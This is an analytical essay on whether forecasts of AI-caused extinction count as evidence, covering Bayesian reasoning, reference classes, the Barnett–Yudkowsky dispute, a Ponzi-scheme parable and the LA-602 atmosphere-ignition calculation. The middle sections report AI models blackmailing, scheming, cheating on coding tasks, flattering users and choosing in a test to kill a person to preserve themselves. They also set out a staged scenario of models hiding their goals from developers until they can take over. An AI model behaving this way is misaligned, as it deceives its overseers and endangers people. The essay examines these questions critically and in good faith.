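# Can predictions of AI catastrophe count as evidence?

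## What "evidence" and "historical" mean in this dispute

Some researchers and writers predict that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or another irreversible loss, or give a probability that it will. People in the field call that outcome "doom" and a person's probability for it "p(doom)". These predictions come up in debates over legislation and how to allocate research money. Many critics dispute the premises, such as the claim that anyone could build such a system. Another criticism, about method, is that evidence comes from the past, and the past contains no AI catastrophe, so even a well-argued prediction of one is not evidence that it will happen.

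In the simplest form of the dispute, a sceptic says there is no evidence for AI doom because nothing like it has ever happened. The other person replies that nothing like it could have happened yet, because nobody has built a system capable of it. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (the discussion site of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good), makes an argument similar to the sceptic's. It takes the base rate of human extinction to be zero and concludes that any estimate of the threat from technology "ought to start from zero". Some sceptics accept part of the reply. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on such probabilities, but they grant in their opening lines that "by the time there is concrete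 evidence, it may be too late".

Whether the answer defeats the sceptic depends on what each of them means by "evidence", and they often mean different things.

### The likelihood ratio

The broadest meaning of "evidence" comes from probability theory. An observation is Bayesian evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and evidence against the hypothesis if it is less probable. Clearer Thinking, a website that teaches reasoning skills, suggests asking how many times more likely the observation is if you are right than if you are wrong. This number is the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 means the observation isn't evidence either way.

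The ratio connects two probabilities: the prior, which a person holds before taking the observation into account, and the posterior, which the person should hold afterwards. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, where a probability of 1 in 20 becomes odds of 1 to 19. For a hypothesis *H* and an observation *E*:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

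In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that water is eroding a dam from the inside, although the dam has stood for years without trouble. Her prior odds are 1 to 19. She then finds cloudy water seeping out at the foot. If such seepage appears at 60% of eroding dams and 5% of sound ones, the likelihood ratio is 12. The odds become 12 to 19, and the probability of erosion rises to 12/31, or about 39%, even though the dam has never failed.

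A quiet year afterwards is also evidence, though weak. If an eroding dam has a 90% chance of getting through the year and a sound one 99.9%, then survival has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, which lowers the engineer's probability that the dam is eroding from 39% to about 36%. Quiet years before the reservoir held any water provide no evidence, because a dam cannot burst with no water behind it. Such a year was certain under either hypothesis, so the ratio is exactly 1, and even a century of them would not change her estimate.

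Someone who says that AI doom could not have happened yet is claiming that the conditions for it did not exist during the period the record covers. This is a factual claim, and it can be true for one theory of doom and false for another. A decade without accidents is some evidence against a theory that predicts a series of worsening accidents before the catastrophe, but not against one that predicts a catastrophe with no smaller accidents first.

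### Past cases and policy studies

Many people who ask for evidence want something much narrower, a record of past cases for calculating a frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a car insurer, which prices a new policy using the frequency of past accidents among similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city. The set of past cases is the reference class. They write that there is no reference class for extinction through AI, although they add that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", since an analyst always needs some intuition to choose one. Their book *AI Snake Oil* puts it more bluntly: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions."

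If they are right, nobody can compute the probability of AI doom the way an insurer computes the probability of a crash. But an observation about AI could still have a likelihood ratio other than 1. The engineer's cloudy water would raise her estimate even if her dam were the first of its design, provided she had some other grounds for her two percentages, such as laboratory tests on soil. Without such grounds, the percentages would be guesses. In Narayanan and Kapoor's case against AI forecasts, this lack of grounds is a stronger objection than the missing frequency table.

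The word "evidence" also appears in debates about government policy, where some people call for AI rules to rest on evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects such calls, including the quotation from *AI Snake Oil*. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on AI regulation, he asked for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science". Several California members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Seventeen researchers, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, wanted the risks behind any highly committal policy to meet "a high evidentiary standard".

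A standard of this sort governs action by setting how strong the support must be before a state imposes burdens on people. It can reasonably vary with the size of the burden. For example, a duty to report accidents needs weaker support than a ban. An observation can therefore be Bayesian evidence and still not meet the standard. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction, since they object to using forecasts of AI catastrophe in public policy but not to making them as an academic exercise.

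Casper and colleagues reply that too high a bar for evidence leads governments to neglect harms that have no precedent. They write that the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986 were one factor that led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes were only weak evidence of safety. If the true chance of losing the vehicle had been 1 in 25 per flight, nine successes in a row would still have happened about 69% of the time, against nearly 100% for a very safe vehicle, which gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.7. The example has a weakness, though, because histories of disaster include the systems that ran well and then failed but leave out the far larger number that kept running well.

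### How the meanings get mixed up

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a January 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how quickly two people can lose track of these distinctions. Its main target was the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) will arrive soon. The author wrote that claims of this kind thoroughly lack evidence and rely instead on stories, home-made predictive models, and evidence for one thing presented as evidence for another. One example was *AI 2027*, a scenario that combines a story with forecasting models. The author also considered existential risk from AI an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

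A commenter asked what neutral test determines whether an argument has evidence behind it. The commenter gave three examples of evidence, even if not strong or definitive evidence: scaling laws (the regular improvement of models as developers use more data and computing power), benchmark scores, and the work of METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The author replied that "evidence" in the post meant what it means in evidence-based policy, which is high-quality studies that other studies corroborate, as opposed to intuitions and anecdotes.

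That could have ended the misunderstanding, but the author did not keep to the policy meaning. Pressed further, the author asked where the post had denied that there was evidence worth considering, allowed that some rigorous studies provide "some meager evidence", and put stories and home-made models at "approximately zero evidential value". These are claims about how strong the evidence is, which likelihood ratios measure. The demand for extraordinary evidence can be expressed the same way. A hypothesis with a prior of 1 in 1,000 needs a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to reach even odds, and evidence with a ratio of 10 raises it only to about 1%. Both people could accept that calculation and stop disagreeing about the word "evidence". The commenter could say that the evidence had multiplied the probability by ten, and the author could say that the claim was still very probably false.

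The commenter made the opposite shift. After establishing that METR's measurements are evidence in the broad sense, the commenter argued that governments and donors should make the best decision they can with the information they have, since doing nothing is a decision too. But a ratio barely above 1 would satisfy the broad definition and justify almost nothing. The commenter partly allowed for this, granting that evidence of almost no value can be rounded down to zero, but argued that much material lies between pseudoscience and studies that have survived scrutiny, and that policy may rest on it when nothing better is available. The author replied that if limited evidence may count, then the existence of life counts as evidence for intelligent design, so there has to be a bar. The commenter's point about the middle ground still seems right, but it makes the dispute depend on how much each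 piece of evidence weighs.

The post's author and the commenter also disagree about a passage in the *International AI Safety Report*, which describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers must often weigh risks "without having a large body of scientific evidence available". The author took this to mean that policymakers can act without evidence, while the commenter took it to mean that they must sometimes act on limited evidence. The wording better supports the commenter's reading, but the author's underlying worry that limited evidence may be too little to act on still stands.

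An earlier thread, under *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, went better. A sceptic (very probably the same person, since the January post describes a comment with this content) put the prior chance that someone develops superintelligence in any given decade at far below 1%. "To overcome this prior, we would need evidence", the sceptic wrote, and recent progress with language models was not good evidence, because it was not progress towards AGI. In Bayesian terms, the sceptic thought such progress was about equally likely whether or not AGI was near. The post's author replied that superintelligence is disproportionately likely to come in decades that already show surprising progress and that lead a fair number of experts to take the possibility seriously. The two disagreed about the size of a likelihood ratio, and facts about the technology could in principle change either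 person's mind.

The accusation that an argument isn't rooted in evidence can mean that the data don't support the conclusion or that a theoretical argument is wrong. *Don't accuse your interlocutor of making arguments that aren’t rooted in evidence* (TFD, 2026) recommends that critics who mean one of these say so, because otherwise the conversation shifts to what counts as evidence and people lose track of the original question.

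### A strong rule and a weak one

The word "historical" is also ambiguous. "Evidence must be historical" can mean that only observations someone has already made, of any kind, count as evidence (the weak historical rule). It can also mean that only past events of the same kind as the predicted event count as evidence about it (the strong historical rule).

The weak rule is close to a truism. Nobody can update on an observation before making it, whether they use Bayes' theorem or Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight. But the rule excludes hardly anything that people cite in the argument over AI. Last month's benchmark score, a model's behaviour in a safety test and a crater are all past observations. Someone who predicts catastrophe from such observations may be reasoning badly, but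 they are not breaking the rule.

The strong rule would bar the engineer from using cloudy water as evidence about the first dam ever built, because no dam would yet have failed. The argument from a base rate of zero comes close to this rule, although *Red teaming existential risk from AI* softens it by granting that the past is only a limited guide to the future. Someone who took "start from zero" literally could not change their mind even with the catastrophe under way, because prior odds of exactly zero stay at zero whatever ratio multiplies them. A defensible version would start from a very low number and let other observations move it, which the strong rule does not allow.

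Narayanan and Kapoor do not hold the strong rule either. They accept estimates of the risk from an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity, though no one has witnessed such an impact, because astronomers can use a physical model to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. They object that predictions of AI catastrophe have neither suitable past cases nor a theory good enough to replace them. Refuting the strong rule therefore does not refute their position, and anyone defending those predictions against their objection has to provide such a theory.

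### What a doom prediction consists of

"A prediction is not evidence" makes more than one claim when applied to a doom prediction, because a doom prediction has three parts. In a well-known example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, argued in *Time* magazine that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies.

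The event Yudkowsky describes lies in the future, so the sceptic is right that it is not evidence for anyone now. Yudkowsky's argument for expecting it is a chain of reasoning whose premises may rest on past observations, so its strength depends on those premises and on how far reasoning can change a probability without new data. The publication of his article is a past event, so it is admissible even under the weak rule. It counts as testimony to the extent that he would have been less likely to write the article if the danger were not real.

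## The case for relying on the historical record

Narayanan and Kapoor ask what a forecaster of catastrophe could show to someone who doubts the forecast, and they accept a good theory as well as past cases. They ask this because they are concerned with governments. In their view, a state that limits people's freedom owes those people a justification, so it needs an explanation for any probability it acts on.

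### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

Three known methods could supply the explanation for a prediction: induction from past cases, deduction from a model of the world, and the forecaster's own judgement.

An inductive forecast is reliable only to the extent that the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. Coin tosses are almost identical. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates for car accidents might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts, which insurers can tolerate. Politics is harder, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015, belonged to wider classes such as failed negotiations and forced currency conversions. Extinction through AI is much less like any past case. Forecasters have tried to use the extinction of animal species, upheavals such as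 the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the two main unknowns, which are whether anyone can develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

Deduction can yield predictions without past cases if the model is good enough. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes gives an exact probability of catching a thief because he has worked out that the thief is hunting for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon. The closest real example is the estimate of asteroid risk, for which scientists can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The models used to forecast AI are much weaker. Several forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are based on the assumption that it needs about as many computations as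 a human brain, and on an assumed figure for the brain. Even a correct figure would not help predict whether people could control such an AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not regard judgement as a separate source of support, because the forecaster is still reasoning from past cases or from a model, but without showing the reasoning. The resulting estimates of AI extinction risk differ by factors of 100 or more. A forecaster could point to a good track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor answer that skill at predicting elections need not carry over to AI. They also argue that a track record cannot reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. Her exaggeration hardly affects her average score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts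 to be 95% sure that the first forecaster came out ahead on the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy.

This conclusion is too strong. The test averages over every question a forecaster answers, and most of those questions have nothing to do with tiny risks. Testing only the estimates of tiny risks takes far less data. Suppose a forecaster gave 1% to 500 unrelated events, each with a true chance of one in a million. If 1% were right, about five of the events should happen, and the chance that none would is 0.7%. Five hundred questions would therefore be enough to show that her estimates were too high. Nobody has 500 questions comparable to AI extinction, so the problem with track records comes back to the problem with induction. Philosophers call it the reference class problem, the difficulty of deciding which past cases a new case belongs with.

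None of this shows that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor say their objection is empirical and better grounds for a forecast could in theory appear. But they also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader asked in the comments how they could be confident of that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable. The question is fair because their claim is also about an unprecedented outcome and would need past cases or a model to support it.

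### Testing a theory on earlier systems

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good enough theory could support predictions of AI catastrophe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the leading theory of AI doom isn't good enough. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they wrote the essay in answer to critics who say the company's work will destroy the world. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares.

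Barnett and colleagues summarise the book as claiming that future AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones, and that once they are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Because this claim is about training methods already in use, Barnett and colleagues expect it to have consequences that researchers can check in existing models.

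They concede that demanding direct evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence "would be unreasonable". They ask instead that the prediction follow from a theory "that has evidential support". They call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions about future superintelligence but none about earlier systems.

This demand is much weaker than the strong historical rule. A theory of how training shapes an AI's aims could meet it without any catastrophe, if it predicted something about current models that rival theories did not, and the prediction turned out to be correct. Barnett and colleagues are in effect asking for a discriminating observation, one to which rival theories assign clearly different probabilities in advance.

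Barnett and colleagues look for evidence in the online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which lists six kinds of incident. One of Anthropic's models blackmailed and schemed, and another regularly cheated on coding tasks. Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic had invented. The chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and chatbots drove some users to delusion or suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory of "alien drives" predicts this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of it is recognisably human, so a theory of human-like drives predicts it better. They add that such behaviour is rare. Millions of people use these systems every day, in situations that never came up in training, and as of November 2025 users had rarely if ever caught one plotting to kill everyone.

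Yudkowsky and Soares think that this good behaviour shows little, because companies train chatbots to act friendly whatever their underlying goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. Generosity would explain the cookies, and so would a plan to poison everyone, but without specific evidence the poison theory is implausible. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get them to behave, and then maintained that their theory had fitted the new facts all along. (Yudkowsky's side answers that a theory can predict where a process ends without predicting the steps on the way.)

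In a paragraph-by-paragraph reply to the essay, S.K. argues that no known model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with hostile aims would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, the absence of attempts is about equally likely whether a model's aims are hostile or friendly, and so is almost no evidence of either. The cookie example doesn't answer this objection. People trust a colleague's cookies because they have long experience of colleagues, nearly all of whom had the chance to poison someone and didn't, and nobody has that experience with AIs.

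Barnett and colleagues also criticize the theory for predicting nothing about present systems, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that it would "most naturally predict" plots that nobody sees. If the theory does predict visible plots, it is falsifiable and the evidence so far counts against it, but if it predicts nothing about present systems, their good behaviour can't count against it. Barnett and colleagues could rightly reply that the theory lacks support either way. But a failed prediction lowers a theory's probability, while making no prediction leaves it at the prior, and their essay does little to establish what the prior should be.

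The six kinds of incident have a similar limitation. S.K. doubts that they all reflect human drives, citing a persona obsessed with spirals that one ChatGPT model developed. S.K. also argues that human drives would be little comfort, because humans have committed genocide. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay adds that an AI's preferences don't have to be alien to be dangerous; they only have to differ from what people collectively want. So even if the incidents are evidence that AIs have human-like drives rather than alien ones, they may not be evidence that AIs are safe.

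Barnett and colleagues attack the theory's reasoning as well as its evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which nobody could have expected to produce a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They consider human learning a better comparison, because a child who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too. Another commenter on the Forum objected that gradient descent adjusts all those connections using one simple measure of error and one standard rule for updating, which would easily fit into DNA. Adjusting every connection therefore doesn't amount to fine control over what the network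 learns. This objection weakens the contrast between gradient descent and evolution, but it doesn't restore the comparison between them. Experiments can measure how closely a model's behaviour follows its training.

Someone can accept the demand for testable predictions and still put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 10%, because an argument with little evidence behind it can be unproven without being wrong. What people want proven then depends largely on their prior. Those who expect new technologies to turn out safe will want proof of danger, while those who find it obviously dangerous to build an agent more powerful than humanity will want proof of safety.

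### Long chains of reasoning

Barnett and colleagues liken the book to theology, partly because it relies on "long chains of abstract reasoning". In *Of Commerce* (1752), Hume warned people who make plans in politics, trade or business never to "connect too long a chain of consequences together", because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning. His next sentence exempts reasoning on general subjects, which he says can hardly be too refined as long as it is sound, so the warning is not a general rule against theorising, though critics of AI forecasts sometimes quote it as one. Just before the warning, in the version printed in his *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, he criticises shallow people who dismiss deeper thinkers as "metaphysicians". His warning applies to a forecast that a particular company will lose control of a particular system in 2030 more than to a claim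 about what training does to learning systems in general, which is closer to the reasoning he defended.

The arithmetic supports part of his warning. If a conclusion needs six steps, and each has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of only 26%. But the length of a chain doesn't by itself make the conclusion improbable. *What are the odds?* (2025) examines a calculation in which humanity has four layers of safety. AI might hit a technical plateau (*T*), or humanity might ban the research, a cultural plateau (*C*). If neither happens, the AIs' goals might keep them from destroying humanity (alignment, *A*), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight, *O*). Doom requires all four layers to fail:

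$$P(\text{doom}) = P(\neg T) \times P(\neg C \mid \neg T) \times P(\neg A \mid \neg T, \neg C) \times P(\neg O \mid \neg T, \neg C, \neg A)$$

The sign ¬ means "not", and each factor is the chance that a layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every factor is 50%, the probability of doom is about 6%. If every factor is 90%, it is about 66%. Each figure may look reasonable to the person who picked it, and there is no table of past cases they could use to check which is closer to the truth.

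Critics who follow the philosopher Karl Popper object mainly that forecasts of AI catastrophe go uncorrected. An engineer who misjudges a beam finds out when it bends under a test load, but a forecaster who chose 90% where 50% was right may not find out for decades. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* allows that forecasts one year ahead, and perhaps five, may be reasonable, but calls longer ones almost useless for policy because nobody can estimate their accuracy.

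Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (2021), goes further and uses an argument from Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* to claim that nobody can predict humanity's long-term future. Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover later, because working out the content of a discovery today would mean making it today. So nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on discoveries. For example, Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and new high-yielding crops were one reason why they didn't. Whether AI leads to catastrophe also depends on discoveries, including discoveries about how to control it.

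Popper's argument is weaker than this use of it suggests. A person can estimate the probability that a research programme will succeed without knowing what the researchers will find, much as a publisher can estimate how many manuscripts will arrive next year without knowing what is in them. Popper explicitly allowed social predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" has that form. His argument is a stronger objection to an unconditional p(doom), which has to account for everything people might discover or decide before the machine exists. For the conditional claim, the question is again whether anyone has tested the theory behind it.

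The argument also applies to reassuring predictions. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, watching for problems and fixing them. This will work for very powerful systems only if the problems show up early, developers notice them and are willing to act, and the fixes keep working as the systems get stronger. This is also a chain of consequences, and an unexpected discovery could break it at any point. Ehrlich's failure doesn't clearly support relying on the historical record either, since he based his forecast on past trends in population and food.

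### Choosing the past cases

A sceptic may answer that without a good theory on either side, people should rely on the base rate of human extinction, which is zero. But the probability this implies for the future depends on what counts as a trial. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for events that have never happened, gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) for the next trial after *n* trials without the event. Humans have survived roughly 3,000 centuries, which gives about a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction in the next one. Someone who instead counts a hundred important technologies gets about 1 in 100 for the next technology. Someone who counts the occasions on which people built a machine more capable than themselves has no trials, so the formula gives 1 in 2. The last number isn't a credible forecast, but all three come from the same record of human survival.

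The historical record is fairly reassuring if AI is classed as a new technology, but grim if its arrival is classed as a more capable species meeting less capable ones, because many large animals died out after humans reached their continents. A commenter on the Forum used the species comparison against Barnett and colleagues, arguing that early humans were cleverer than other species for a long time without dominating them, until a further jump in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* "wreak havoc across the globe".

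Another participant in the thread questioned whether humans are more powerful than all other organisms combined, calculating that humans account for only 0.7% of the energy that living things use. The first commenter replied that power here means the ability to change the world according to one's preferences, and that humans clearly dominate by that measure. The sceptic still put the chance that a single being will dominate all others within ten years below 0.001%, but admitted that this bound was "just a guess". Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to accept this kind of number from people who predict doom.

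Defenders of the historical record can reply that some reference classes have better support than others. Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, the similarity of the processes, seems to favour the technology class. Companies design and test AI systems, and lose customers if the systems don't follow instructions, whereas mammoths had no influence on how humans developed. The technology class also contains far more cases. Defenders can also point to direct experience with AI. Barnett and colleagues judge that language models became "dramatically more controllable" between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI found problems and patched them.

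This is a good reply, and it is probably right for systems like today's. Giving both classes equal weight would ignore most of what is known about how companies make AI. But applying the similarity test requires a theory of which similarities matter. Planes became safer because engineers could ground them, take them apart and change them, and the planes could not resist. An AI that could resist changes would lack the feature that made the older technologies correctable, even if a company had built it for customers in the usual way. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* with a Ponzi scheme whose spokesman cites the returns it has paid so far.

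Barnett and colleagues expect no sudden jump from AIs too weak to resist control to AIs able to destroy humanity. They offer Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody could easily shut the company down but it can't take over the world. They argue that AIs will pass through the same middle range, where developers will be able to observe problems and correct them. The history of cars and planes can't confirm this, because no car or plane was ever in that range. But it is a testable prediction about systems that come before superintelligence, which is the kind of prediction they ask Yudkowsky and Soares to make. It would fail if AIs in the middle range hid their problems, or if fixes that worked on weaker models stopped working on stronger ones.

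## The case for predicting from tested theory

Barnett and colleagues want any forecast of catastrophe to come from a theory supported by evidence. In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, a dialogue from March 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that every forecast comes from a theory, including the forecast that things will go on as before.

### A fund that has always paid

In the dialogue, the Spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated tells an audience that everyone who invested with Bernie Bankman got back 144% of their money after two years, and that only "elaborate theoretical analyses" could lead anyone to expect a different result next time. An Epistemologist answers that people have observed the past payments but not the next ones. To predict those, the Spokesperson needs a rule that future investors will do as well as past investors, and nobody has observed that rule either. A rival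 theory, in which Bankman pays early investors with later investors' money, fits the same payments. Nobody can directly observe whether Bankman is honest, so anyone with a view on it has inferred it.

A Scientist in the audience accepts the logic but still feels that extending the record takes fewer assumptions. The Epistemologist asks whether he expects the 20% annual returns to continue until the end of the universe. He doesn't. He thinks a nuclear war would end them, for example, and his reasons come from physics. The Scientist then suggests extending observations only to similar conditions, but somebody has to decide which conditions matter. When 2025 began, every existing measurement of the electron's mass had been made before 2025, but no physicist thinks the date makes a difference.

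Yudkowsky accepts that simpler reasoning is sometimes better. He thinks it is right to expect the electron's mass to stay the same, because the electron has no known parts and no other known fact bears on the question. He also accepts forecasts from a reference class if there is only one defensible class and the new case is as similar to its members as they are to each other. For example, people can predict when they will finish their holiday shopping from when they finished in earlier years. AI fails the first condition, because it could be classed with new technologies or with more capable species, and the two classes lead to opposite predictions.

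The past payments don't even have to favour honesty. If an honest fund were certain to pay 144%, and a fraudulent one had an even chance of collapsing first, each round of payments would favour honesty by 2 to 1. But real investments go up and down. Suppose an honest fund with the same average return has a 1 in 20 chance of paying almost exactly 144% over any two years, while Bankman can pay whatever he promised until the money runs out. Each round then favours fraud by 10 to 1, and three rounds favour it by 1,000 to 1. The two calculations use the same payments and differ only in their theory of how honest funds behave.

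The dialogue then applies this to AI through a Listener, who describes five stages. In the first, today's models are too weak for anyone to learn much from their good behaviour. In the second, models talk openly about crude plans to wipe out humanity, and companies train them to stop. In the third, models have more coherent goals, but training can still change the goals or suppress talk of them. In the fourth, models know what their developers want to see and show it to them. In the fifth, they expect to win, and they kill everyone. If this is right, good behaviour in the fourth stage has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because a friendly model and a scheming one would act alike.

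The Listener calls this account oversimplified and admits to guessing about the later stages. The dialogue shows that good behaviour so far doesn't rule those stages out, but it provides no evidence that AI will go through them.

### What the parable takes from experience

Several readers complained that nobody argues like the Spokesperson. One reviewer looked for people who claim that AI will stay safe because it hasn't killed everyone yet, and found none. Another reader suggested Barnett and colleagues as an example, but the reviewer pointed out that they also argue about hidden causes: they ask whether human-like or alien drives better explain what models do.

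A commenter who searched for empiricist arguments about AI risk found milder positions. The economist Alex Tabarrok wanted to see that AI was dangerous before anyone halted its development at an early stage. Another writer, drawing on Hume, argued that only experience with AI systems, present or future, could show how a superintelligence would behave. Both writers come close to requiring historical evidence, but neither holds the strong historical rule, because both allow for warning signs from systems that have not caused a catastrophe.

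Another commenter objected that a real empiricist would look at more than one fund. She would compare Bankman's returns with ordinary ones, and she would know that people who offer amazing deals have usually turned out to be swindlers. This argument refutes the Spokesperson using only past cases. A critic replied that it takes a theory to prefer the class of "people who offer amazing deals" to the class of "Bankman's past payments". Someone answered that common sense is enough. It probably is enough for investment funds, but only because so many people have already learned which similarities matter there.

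The parable's main weakness is that readers side with the Epistemologist at once because they already know how Ponzi schemes end. Charles Ponzi's collapsed in 1920 and Bernard Madoff's in 2008. There is no similar record of AIs that behaved well until they were strong enough to take over. One commenter also guessed that the share of machine-learning experts who doubt AI doom is far larger than the share of economists who believe in Ponzi schemes. If so, the doubters are unlikely to have missed something obvious.

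But the case against Bankman doesn't depend entirely on earlier frauds. The Epistemologist could work it out from arithmetic even if nobody had ever run such a scheme. If the fund earns nothing and investors withdraw their 144% after two years, then in the long run its deposits have to grow by 44% every two years. In under ninety years, a fund that starts with 1,000 investors and relies on equal stakes would need more investors than there are people on Earth.

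But the arithmetic shows only that a fund without earnings must fail. To conclude that Bankman's fund has no earnings, she also needs to know how hard it is to earn 20% every year and what people will do for money. She would have learned both from experience, even in a world without Ponzi schemes. So a forecast can be convincing without past events of the same kind, but this one still relies on tested knowledge.

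The dialogue's other examples work the same way. A farmer feeds a turkey every day until just before Thanksgiving, then kills it. The neighbours aren't surprised, because they know why people keep turkeys. Proton decay is a harder case. The Scientist expects protons to decay one day, though nobody has seen it happen, because decay follows from the simplest equations that explain other observations. The Epistemologist replies that he also predicts from the simplest worldview that fits what he has seen. But one of the simplest theories of proton decay predicted decays often enough for the detectors of the 1980s to record them, and they recorded none. A theory can fit everything known and still fail its first new test, so fit and simplicity alone are a poor basis for confidence about an unprecedented event. Convincing forecasts of such events are hard to find without a tested theory behind them.

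### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Nuclear physicists had to make such a forecast during the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, because some of them worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Great heat can make light nuclei, such as those of the nitrogen that makes up most of the air, collide hard enough to fuse. Fusion releases more heat, so in principle the reaction could spread around the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the view from that time that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take the chance.

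The atmosphere had never caught fire, but that was little comfort, because no one had ever heated air to such temperatures. The physicists had to rely on theory. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in Los Alamos report LA-602 in 1946, a year after the first test.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how fast fusing nitrogen nuclei would add energy to the hot air with how fast the air would lose it. Electrons in the air pick up some of that energy and radiate it away, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Physicists understood the radiation well, but nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react at these energies. The three therefore deliberately chose values that would favor the spread of the reaction. In one version of the calculation,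 they assumed that every collision between two nuclei would produce a reaction.

Even then, the losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to the report's summary, reprinted by Inside Science. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains at a little over 100 billion degrees. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken bombs far larger than any then planned, and another effect would have drained energy from a fireball that large.

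The three physicists left open a distant possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way, and they called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Later calculations were more reassuring. They showed that the oceans could burn only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons set them off.

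Anyone who rejects all forecasts about unprecedented events would have had no grounds for calling the first nuclear test safe. LA-602 is a good example of such a forecast. It lists the ways energy enters and leaves the air, uses tested physics for most of them, and reaches a conclusion that holds even with a pessimistic value for the main unknown. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. One of the quantities that matters most is how far a model's good behaviour in training would carry over to a situation where it could seize power, and researchers can't yet bound this tightly enough to settle the question. This is a problem for confident forecasts of either safety or catastrophe.

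### Castle Bravo

People can also go wrong with tested physics if they leave something out. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its official yield is 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT, but the designers had expected about 5 or 6 megatons. Clark (2001) gives the lower figure in *Re: Igniting the atmosphere ref*, a mailing-list post that recommends a book by Bernard O'Keefe, who attended most of the American tests. Clark adds that experienced observers 50 miles away thought for a few seconds that the atmosphere had caught fire.

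The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits and produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers counted on this reaction and expected lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, to contribute almost nothing. But the very fast neutrons inside the bomb split lithium-7 too, yielding tritium and a spare neutron. The extra tritium fed more fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the bomb's uranium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

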